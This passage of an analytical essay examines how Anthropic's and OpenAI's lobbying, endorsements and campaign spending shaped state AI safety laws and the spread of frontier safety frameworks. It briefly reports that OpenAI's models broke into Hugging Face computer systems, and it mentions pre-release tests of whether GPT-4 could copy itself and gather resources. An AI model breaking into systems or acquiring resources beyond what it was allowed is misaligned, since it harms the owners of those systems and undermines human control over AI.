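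The point about customers applies only to startups that build products on other companies' models. Most startups do, and Anthropic would lose by harming them. But a startup that trains its own frontier model is a competitor, and Anthropic could gain if that company's costs went up.

The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's claim is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei thinks. Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture.

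In response to Baker's comments on X, Amodei wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as capture, while people elsewhere tend to see it as a check on corporate power. He thought both views too simple, because a regulation's effect depends on its contents. He said that Anthropic tries hard to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. In the debate that followed, Sacks called the idea of a regulatory agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese companies faced no such constraint.

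Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, largely sided with Amodei, comparing AI developers with San Francisco's restaurants. Food safety rules probably favour large chains, which can spread the cost of compliance, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants and its residents are better off with the rules. The comparison is weak evidence about the number of frontier developers, since opening a restaurant is far cheaper than training a frontier model. Kahn argues more convincingly that a rule that helps large companies is regulatory capture only if the public loses by it. Sacks's accusation about Anthropic's motives does not establish that the public would lose.

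### Which requests would cost the company something?

A company's request for a rule is better evidence of concern about safety if the rule would burden the company more than its competitors. By this standard, Anthropic's support in 2025 for transparency laws is weak evidence, because the company already published a framework and system cards.

A government power to block models would be a greater burden on a leading company, because a regulator that tests for dangerous abilities is most likely to stop the most capable model while competitors' weaker ones stay on sale. In June 2026, the month Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, the Trump administration told the company to suspend foreigners' access to its two most powerful models. Anthropic took them offline for everyone, WIRED reports, and objected that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent process.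 It still continued to ask for a federal power to block models.

However, a company risks little by making requests that nobody expects Congress to grant, and Anthropic's requests in June were ambitious enough to reasonably raise that suspicion. The lobbying did hurt Anthropic politically, since it earned Anthropic a public enemy in the White House while the company held a defence agreement worth up to $200 million. But a company might accept that harm for the sake of safety or for larger profits later.

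OpenAI's request of August 2026 is more ambiguous. The company had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but now asked California to add duties to the law. Developers would have to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as break-ins to computer systems, during training and testing, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI had been strengthening its own security, at "great cost and delays to frontier research."

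OpenAI made the request a month after its models broke into Hugging Face. It was already paying for much of what it asked California to require, which put it in roughly the position of the committed leader in the invented example. A law would make its competitors pay too, so one would expect this request both from a company frightened by its own models and from one that wanted its competitors to have the same costs.

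Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such duties could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers. New companies would have to pay for more staff, monitoring technology and internal committees. OpenAI made the same argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state requirements. It told Newsom that large firms could absorb the costs but that "early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary and could still benefit OpenAI.

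### Who would be exempt?

A company that mainly wanted to raise small competitors' costs would not ask lawmakers to exempt them. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and proposed an early version of it. In July 2025, Anthropic had given a cut-off of around $100 million in annual revenue as an example, and the California legislature exempted considerably larger companies than that. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, because smaller frontier developers must still report safety incidents.

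Even so, the $500 million limit is high. By August 2026, Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $65 billion, according to the Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, so a company with almost 1% of Anthropic's sales could avoid most of the law's duties. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's work with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching the limit.

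WIRED named three companies that might reach the threshold fairly soon: Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral. Each had raised billions of dollars, though their revenues were far below Anthropic's. A leading company would most want to slow down new competitors like these. Anthropic's June framework would cover them earlier than the state laws do because it uses a spending test.

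A model can be dangerous before it has earned any money, so someone concerned only with safety would want this rule. A critic could still call it a way of catching well-funded rivals before they have customers. The exemption for small firms is evidence against the claim that Anthropic is trying to crush startups in general, but it doesn't rule out a wish to burden a few serious competitors.

A leading company also has a self-interested reason to support exemptions. Amodei told KQED that "we don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition." A company worried about that accusation would back an exemption whatever its other motives were.

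OpenAI's position on company size is less clear. In September 2026, it asked Congress to base rules on models' capabilities rather than their developers' size, but also said the rules should apply only to the handful of companies building the most powerful models, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. These requests would conflict if a small company built one of those models.

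### What happens to open-weight models?

Sacks argues that Anthropic's preferred rules would leave too few companies in control of frontier AI. Open-weight models are central to this worry because they let businesses use AI without buying access from a company like Anthropic or OpenAI.

Fernandez told WIRED that Anthropic had not specifically targeted open models in any state bill it endorsed. He said the rules should depend on a model's abilities, regardless of how it was built. Amodei said in August that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. OpenAI went a little further in September, saying lawmakers should not use a national framework to restrict open models.

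A rule that treats open and closed models alike can still be much harder on open ones. If a regulator finds that a closed model can help people make a pathogen, the developer can switch off access or add safeguards. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do neither. Amodei has called for governments to have the power to reverse the release of dangerous models. That is feasible for Claude but almost impossible for an open model, so a regulator would have to judge an open model before release. A cautious regulator might well approve few of the most capable ones. That would help Anthropic commercially, but it is also a real safety problem that open models are so hard to recall.

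In June 2026, Anthropic sent the US government a letter accusing Alibaba of systematically prompting Claude in order to train its own AI tools on the answers. WIRED reports that some AI researchers dismissed this as another form of regulatory capture. They believed Anthropic wanted the government to ban open-weight Chinese models, so that thousands of American businesses using them would have to switch to other models, possibly Anthropic's.

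Anthropic would probably gain from such a ban. But Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was the only frontier company to restrict sales of AI services to companies under Chinese control, and that it had given up significant short-term revenue by doing so. This supports the view that its worries about China are sincere, though it doesn't show that a ban would benefit anyone but Anthropic.

### The Illinois dispute over liability

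A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection might offer to publish a safety framework in exchange for immunity from lawsuits. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought a federal liability shield would be the "lowest-hanging fruit" for AI companies to rally behind, according to *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, a press report reproduced by the California State Senate. Anthropic and OpenAI had the chance to support a state version in Illinois.

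In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". The bill defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused or materially enabled by a model. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

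To earn this protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a summary of its risk assessments at release. The protocol needed only a high-level summary of the company's tests and safeguards and an "illustrative summary" of what the company might do if a model reached a threshold. A developer would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

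Suppose a developer publishes a protocol with cursory tests for biological weapons and follows it. A terrorist then uses the developer's model to make a pathogen that kills 200 people. The victims' families could hold the developer liable only if they showed that it had acted recklessly or intentionally. If the pathogen had harmed only 60 people and done less than $1 billion in damage, the shield would not have applied and the families could have sued under ordinary law, so the developer would have had less protection than after the worse disaster.

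OpenAI supported the bill, telling Wired that its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. In April, Anthropic came out against it. Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." That exaggerated the bill's scope, but only slightly for the disasters it covered. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, also quotes two legal scholars who criticised the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University explained that a company's state of mind does not usually matter in deciding legal responsibility for highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

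In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield in SB 3444. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and had said nothing about the shield. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, had asked Newsom on OpenAI's behalf to let companies satisfy state law through federal and international frameworks. SB 3444 similarly let a developer with a suitable protocol qualify by accepting the European Union's requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models.

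But Niedermeyer's explanation is hard to accept, because the shield was the point of the bill. SB 3444 imposed no independent duty to publish a protocol. Publishing one was a condition of the protection, and the European and federal routes were alternative ways to earn it. Without the shield, very little of the bill would have remained. Its sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

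The bill missed its deadline, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). By then, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, which became law in July. SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*) and leaves enforcement to state officials.

Anthropic's opposition to the liability shield is the best evidence in this record that the company wants more than a commercial advantage. It already published a framework, so it could have qualified for the protection with little extra work. It also had more to lose from a lawsuit than a startup, which could simply declare bankruptcy. Anthropic may have expected to look more careful than its competitors in court, and opposing a bill that experts thought unlikely to pass required little sacrifice. But its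 position was consistent. It had made liability central to its proposal for SB 1047 in 2024, and in June 2026 it said that complying with a federal safety law should not protect companies from liability under other state laws.

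## How much did the companies' lobbying shape the laws?

A company can strongly support a law and still have little influence on whether it passes. In California, Anthropic commented on the ideas behind SB 53 and later endorsed the bill, but the text already included the duty to publish a safety framework two months before the endorsement. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act without Anthropic's support. Anthropic has spent most of its money on influencing politics since both states acted.

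### Four ways to influence a law

The most direct way for a company to influence a law is to supply the text, which leaves wording in the law that matches the company's own. It can also advise the people who write the bill, in meetings and comments that are often private. Once a bill exists, the company can endorse it, which makes it politically safer for a hesitant governor to sign. It can also fund election campaigns, hoping to change who makes the laws or what lawmakers are afraid to vote for.

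For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024. They showed each expert a table of channels through which companies might influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI policy. The experts were mainly Americans from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, plus one current and one former congressional staffer. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

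Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews and direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, and it can happen before a bill exists. One expert worried that announcements like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want their existing practices written into law to avoid new compliance costs while their competitors had to catch up.

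That is very close to lobbying by a leader, but only a minority of the experts were concerned about it. Most were more worried that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

The study is more useful for identifying channels of influence than for judging how much each one matters. The sample was small and not random, and the counts record how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often it changed a law. The interviews also took place before any American state had a frontier safety law. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a later study, catalogued 249 instances of what it classifies as capture and also found that influence over public debate was among the most common types. This kind of influence is the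 hardest to trace in a particular bill.

### Who wrote SB 53?

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025 as a much smaller bill. It protected whistleblowers at AI companies and included plans for a public computing cluster, but it did not require anyone to publish a safety framework. Its sponsors were Encode and two other advocacy groups. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps draft it, so these groups had a more direct way to shape the text than any AI company had.

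The requirement for safety frameworks came after Governor Newsom's working group had reported. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. They took no position on any bill, but they recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders evaluate models, and that the state collect reports of incidents. Among other historical examples, they cited the tobacco industry, which had kept its own evidence of harm from the public. Wiener rewrote SB 53 three weeks after their final report and presented the new version as applying their recommendations.

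| Date in 2025 | What happened in California | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| **Early in the year** | Wiener introduces SB 53 without a framework duty | |
| **March** | The working group publishes its draft report | Comments publicly on the draft |
| **17 June** | The working group publishes its final report | |
| **7 July** | | Publishes its own transparency proposal |
| **9 July** | Wiener adds the framework duty to SB 53 | |
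| **8 September** | The bill is close to its final votes | Endorses the bill |
| **29 September** | Newsom signs it | |

Anthropic's March comments on the working group's draft are the best public evidence that it tried to advise the people shaping the law. It welcomed the draft's emphasis on transparency and pointed out that no rule required developers to have a safety policy or publish one. Wiener added such a rule four months later. But the draft had emphasised transparency before Anthropic commented, and Wiener had been trying to make safety protocols compulsory since SB 1047 in 2024.

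Anthropic's July proposal is probably not the source of SB 53's text, because Wiener published his amendment only two days later and a bill of that length takes longer to write. Anthropic could have discussed the same ideas with his office earlier in the year, which the publication dates would not show.

The main decision, to require developers to publish a framework, came before Anthropic endorsed the bill. Anthropic listed that requirement among the things the bill already did. The legislature passed the bill within days of the endorsement, without the additions Anthropic had asked for.

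Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller firms. If he is right, the company had some influence on who the law covers. This is the clearest known case of Anthropic affecting the law's text, though the only evidence is the company's own word.

Another late change is harder to attribute. Shortly before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, lawmakers removed a section requiring independent audits. This brought the bill closer to Anthropic's July proposal, under which companies would certify their own compliance. It also suited the companies and trade groups that wanted no bill at all, and any of them could have pressed for it.

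### New York acted without Anthropic's support

The RAISE Act is a useful comparison because Anthropic did not back it when the legislature voted. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025. It would have required developers to write a "safety and security protocol", the term SB 1047 had used a year earlier. The version that passed in June would also have barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which went well beyond disclosure.

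Anthropic took no official position at the time, but Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could threaten smaller companies. Gounardes rejected the criticism because the bill covered only the largest developers. The legislature voted to require safety frameworks before Anthropic published its July proposal and despite Clark's public criticism.

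Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a narrower law, which she signed in December. It took much of its text from California's SB 53 and dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. Anthropic welcomed the result. Any influence the company had on the final wording probably came through the California law.

### The other side's lobbying

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state law by following federal and international frameworks. The law Newsom signed has its own framework requirement, but it lets the state accept an equivalent federal rule in place of its incident-reporting requirement. OpenAI later praised the law for making it easier to align with federal rules. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill and still got part of what it wanted, which makes it harder to read the final text as a victory for Anthropic.

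Trade associations lobbied more openly than most of their members. The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, whose backers include Google, opposed SB 53. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it, but it had recently set up a political group, the American Technology Excellence Project. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that the group was meant partly to counter efforts to regulate AI in the states. Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* claims that Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and others want Congress to override all state AI laws. Tech Oversight campaigns against these companies, and the companies' positions on particular federal bills have varied more than this claim suggests.

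### The attempt to ban state AI laws

Congress posed the greatest threat to both state laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. If the Senate had agreed, California and New York might have been unable to enforce their laws.

Anthropic was unusual among AI companies in fighting the ban. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, citing unnamed sources, that the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote against it. White House officials were angry and complained about the former Biden staff Anthropic had hired. A week later, Amodei made his opposition public in the *New York Times*. He called a ten-year ban too blunt when AI was changing so quickly and asked Congress for a federal transparency standard instead.

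On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. A margin that large suggests that many others besides Anthropic influenced the senators. Forty state attorneys general opposed the ban, as did groups concerned about children's safety. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who wanted to protect her state's musicians from AI imitations, agreed to a weaker ban and then withdrew her support the day before the vote. Her decision probably mattered much more than Anthropic's lobbying.

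The ban's failure also shows that heavy spending does not guarantee success. Minkin's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes* reports that eight large technology companies, including Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI, spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, and describes the ban as "heavily backed by Big Tech". The money covered every subject they lobbied on, so nobody can tell how much went towards the ban.

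### What the companies spend on federal lobbying

Anthropic registered to lobby in 2023 and spent $210,000 that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Meta spent $5.1 million and Google $3 million in the third quarter of 2023 alone, Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported. OpenAI spent about $260,000 in all of 2023. In 2024, Anthropic spent about $700,000 and OpenAI nearly $1.8 million.

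The table gives more recent federal spending in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from several reports on the companies' disclosures, including Raw Story for Google's parent company and Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* for Meta and OpenAI. Most of the quarterly figures for 2026 come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) gives Meta's figure for the third quarter.

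| | All of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta** | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| **Google** | 16.6 (all of Alphabet) | 2.9 | 3.6 | Typically over 3 |
| **Anthropic** | 3.1 | 1.6 | Nearly 2.0 | 2.1 |
| **OpenAI** | Just under 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Anthropic has outspent OpenAI on lobbying in every quarter of 2026. By September it had spent about $5.6 million, well above its total for 2025. Meta spent more than three times as much as Anthropic over the same nine months. Published totals differ slightly because some include only a company's own lobbyists and others add the outside firms it hires.

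These sums are weak evidence of who shaped SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Federal filings do not cover lobbying in Sacramento or Albany, and Anthropic spent more in the first nine months of 2026 than in the previous three years combined. The filings also cover many subjects besides safety. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed export controls, military procurement, energy for data centres, health care and children's online safety. It also listed AI legislation and standards as a general topic, but none of the bills it named would have required safety frameworks.

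The same report lists seven lobbyists who had contacted Congress and the White House for Anthropic. The three new ones had all worked in Congress. One had been a congressman's deputy chief of staff until that January, and another had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had expected such hiring to increase once AI rules were in force. Staff with these contacts can get Anthropic a meeting, but the filings do not record what they asked for or whether anyone agreed.

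### Campaign money came later and was much larger

Anthropic has put far more money into elections than into lobbying. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That $40 million is about seven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

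The rival network, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules in place of state laws. It raised more than $125 million in 2025 and began 2026 with over $70 million, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists among its largest named donors OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Brockman gave the money personally, not through OpenAI, but it is reasonable to see it as a sign of what the company's leaders wanted.

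This money cannot explain why the two legislatures passed their bills. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, two months before Leading the Future launched, and SB 53 became law that September. The money might have affected the final negotiations in New York, because Leading the Future released an advertisement against Bores in December 2025, while Hochul was deciding what to do with his bill. But Hochul had her own reasons to want a law like California's, and no public evidence connects her changes to the advertisement.

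Bores was running for Congress, and his race became the most direct test of the two networks. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. A state legislator considering a similar bill might conclude that it can attract well-funded opponents, and that outspending them may not be enough to win an election.

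The results in November were better for Public First. Wiener won a seat in the House with its help, as did Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Overall, Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races uncalled, when NDTV Profit reported the results.

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway, so its higher success rate does not show that its money worked better. Public First's victories are also weak evidence of its influence, since Democrats did well across the country. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election, so most of their influence would have come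 in the primaries.

Public concern may matter more to future laws than either network. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two issues, so many of these voters may have been thinking of data centres' effect on electricity bills. Still, the result would give politicians a reason to regulate AI companies even if Anthropic had spent nothing.

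### What would have passed without Anthropic?

The California legislature would probably have passed some version of SB 53 even if no AI company had lobbied for it. The year before, it had passed SB 1047 despite objections from OpenAI, Google and Meta and with only hesitant support from Anthropic. SB 53 required much less of companies. Its author, Scott Wiener, also had three sponsoring organisations and a report from the governor's own experts. New York's legislature passed a stronger bill without Anthropic's support, which also suggests that company support wasn't necessary.

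The effect of lobbying on Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is less certain. He had vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, and OpenAI and the trade associations gave him reasons to veto SB 53 too. Anthropic's endorsement let him point to a leading developer that considered the bill's duties workable. But he could also say that the bill followed advice he had commissioned, and this was probably the stronger reason to sign. Newsom has not said publicly how much the endorsement mattered to him.

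Anthropic may have had more influence on what kind of law was possible. In 2024 it had argued against letting California enforce a safety standard before any harm occurred, and SB 53 relied on disclosure instead. But Newsom's veto had also pushed Wiener towards a milder bill, and Wiener would have needed one that Newsom might sign even if Anthropic had said nothing in 2024. The working group also recommended disclosure.

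SB 53's findings call published frameworks an industry best practice, which legislators could hardly have done if no developer had published one. Anthropic published the first, so it made this argument available earlier than it would otherwise have been. That influence came from adopting a framework, and Anthropic would have had it even if it had never lobbied.

The largest uncertainty is how the framework duty entered SB 53 between March and July 2025. Emails or drafts exchanged between Wiener's office, the sponsors and Anthropic could show that the company suggested the duty, or that Wiener had decided on it before they spoke. Without them, the public record supports the view that lobbying modestly influenced the bill's text and may have influenced the governor's decision to sign it. It does not support the claim by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that Anthropic was principally responsible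 for the states' laws.

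## Did lobbying spread frameworks before any law required them?

Lobbying probably did little to spread the first frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by the spring of 2025, before any law required it. As far as the public record shows, it was in July 2024 that Anthropic first asked legislators to require every frontier developer to have one. By then, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs, and sixteen companies had promised governments they would have one. Anthropic's example may have mattered much more than its requests, since its Responsible Scaling Policy gave companies and officials something to copy.

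### When each company published

The table leaves out the promises that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023, which covered areas such as testing and security but not publishing a framework.

| Company | First framework | Government requests or pledges about frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 19 September 2023 | British request, the same month |
| **OpenAI** | 18 December 2023 | British request |
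| **Google DeepMind** | 17 May 2024 | British request; Seoul pledge four days later |
| **Magic** | July 2024 | Seoul pledge, but Magic was not an original signatory |
| **Naver** | Mid-2024 | Seoul pledge |
| **Meta, Microsoft, Amazon** | February 2025 | British request and Seoul pledge |
| **G42, Cohere, xAI** | February 2025 (xAI's was a draft) | Seoul pledge |
| **NVIDIA** | Early 2025 | Seoul pledge, which it joined after the summit |

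The second framework came out three months after the first, and the third came out five months after that. If companies were emulating one another, we would expect scattered dates like these. Six companies then published frameworks in February 2025, when governments met in Paris for the summit that the Seoul pledge had set as its deadline. This clustering suggests that governments brokered the adoption of these six frameworks.

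### The British request of September 2023

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, asked leading AI companies in September 2023 to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six that did so on 27 October: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a government page of links to the replies, also lists Inflection. These are the same seven companies that had made promises to the White House in July.

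Officials asked about nine subjects, six of which came from those July promises. The subject concerning frameworks, "responsible capability scaling", was new. The UK Government had its own reason to want quick voluntary action. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) welcomed interim measures that companies could adopt while governments learned more about the technology.

On the day the replies came out, officials published their own guidance, also called *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). They suggested that companies decide in advance which risks were unacceptable, attach specific safeguards to each threshold, and prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Companies could set lower "buffer" thresholds so a model would trigger safeguards before it became dangerous. Officials also warned that just possessing some models could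 be dangerous because someone might steal them. The RSP, published five weeks earlier, contained all of these ideas.

Other parts of the guidance look more like the work of government. Officials wanted companies to tell the authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before releasing it. They also suggested that companies might accept a risk only once it was "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard phrase in British health and safety practice. They presented the whole document as a list of options and required none of them.

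### Who advised the officials?

In the chapter on capability scaling, the UK Government did not say who invented the idea. It said only that AI companies already used some of the practices in the guidance, while academics and civil society groups were considering others. It thanked about a dozen organisations and academics for commenting on drafts, discussing research questions or suggesting practices. They included the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded and which then included ARC Evals (now METR). Christiano also sat on the panel that reviewed a UK Government (2023) discussion paper on AI risks for the same summit.

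Officials showed the guidance to the companies before publishing it. Anthropic therefore had a chance to comment, but so did its rivals.

In its press release, the government said that several companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into action. *AI Safety Policies*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, scored the companies' replies against the guidance, giving Anthropic 82% overall and Amazon 58%. But it found that only Anthropic had published a responsible capability scaling policy, so the RSP was the only complete public example officials could use.

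The idea probably came from ARC Evals (now METR), either directly or through Anthropic. METR, Anthropic and OpenAI all trace it there. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to comply with new laws, says the company's approach draws on the proposal for such policies "first introduced by METR". A company might prefer to credit a non-profit over a competitor, but OpenAI's account agrees with Anthropic's.

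Anthropic published the RSP on 19 September, and public accounts place Donelan's request in the same month without giving a day, so it is unclear how the idea reached government. If she wrote before the 19th, officials must have heard of the idea privately or arrived at something similar themselves.

### How close was the guidance to Anthropic's policy?

IAPS compared the two texts in March 2024. Its four researchers each chose six practices, out of the 27 in the British chapter on capability scaling, that they thought any scaling policy needed in order to work. They kept the practices that at least two of them had chosen and merged a closely related pair, which left seven.

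IAPS praised the RSP for its planning for a pause and for Anthropic's promise to keep reducing a risk until it fell below a target, rather than only to follow certain steps. But Anthropic wrote almost nothing about informing governments, and mentioned consulting them only about loosening its own restrictions in an emergency. IAPS also wanted outsiders to verify test results from ASL-3 onwards, one level earlier than Anthropic had suggested.

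IAPS considered the thresholds too vague for two experts to apply in the same way. Anthropic had tentatively said that a model might reach ASL-4 once AI became the main source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. IAPS took this to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from everything else. It cited an estimate that, without AI, the chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people was above 1% a year. The most permissive limit IAPS found in other industries for accidents of that size was 0.01% a year. On that reading, a model could create about 100 times as much risk as that limit allows before Anthropic moved it to ASL-4.

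That figure depends on a single estimate of a very uncertain risk and one reading of a provisional threshold. But the threshold was vague, and the British guidance had asked for thresholds specific enough that different observers would agree on whether a model had reached them.

IAPS wanted to improve scaling policies and did not investigate where either text came from. Its results still help answer that question. The RSP would have done well on every practice if officials had simply copied it, but it did not. Officials seem to have taken the basic structure from work by Anthropic and ARC Evals and added demands that suited a government.

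### What OpenAI borrowed

In its 26 October 2023 reply to the British request, OpenAI (2023) announced that it was developing a "Preparedness Framework", and it published the first version on 18 December. It explained that it had avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's abilities can grow greatly without a large increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. OpenAI clearly had Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in mind, if only to distinguish its own framework from it.

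The reply also describes the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI and Microsoft already ran jointly, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. The board had reviewed GPT-4, which OpenAI released six months before Anthropic published the RSP. Its authority covered only the release of models, not their training. OpenAI said it was using lessons from the GPT-4 review to design the new framework.

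OpenAI's framework shares the RSP's if-then structure, but Anthropic gave each model a single safety level, while OpenAI rated each model separately for cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. It rated them low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. A model that could find serious software flaws by itself might rate "high" before safeguards. OpenAI could release it if safeguards brought it down to "medium". If it stayed at "high", OpenAI could keep developing it but not release it. If it stayed at "critical", OpenAI would have to stop developing the model.

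OpenAI promised to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled, which points more specifically to Anthropic or ARC Evals as an influence. Anthropic had used the same unusual measure, with a fourfold increase as the threshold. In their guidance, British officials recommended testing at several checkpoints but did not define them by effective compute.

Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's work on the framework, gave Axios a reason for it: "we really need to have science" (*OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). OpenAI (2023) described the framework as another way of keeping its July promises to the White House. It also acknowledged that other organisations had published Responsible Scaling Policies, and it encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar.

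People and ideas had moved between these organisations for years, so they didn't need a government to connect them. Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders came from OpenAI, as did Christiano. OpenAI had also let the Alignment Research Center test GPT-4 before release to see whether the model could copy itself and gather resources.

### What Google DeepMind borrowed

Google DeepMind had the outline of a framework seven months before it published one. Its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described sorting future models into categories of risk, each with recommended safeguards. The company would place a model in a category before training, check during training that the model was not becoming much more capable than predicted, and apply the matching safeguards afterwards. It said it was still exploring this approach. Google DeepMind already had a team working on the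 problem, so the British request cannot have been the only reason for its work, but it made the company describe its plans in public.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says it was informed by the wider discussion of "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's phrase. A footnote cites the British guidance, the non-profit ARC Evals, and two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the acknowledgements thank METR for its expertise. Allan Dafoe, who helped lead the work, had earlier founded GovAI, which had commented on the British guidance.

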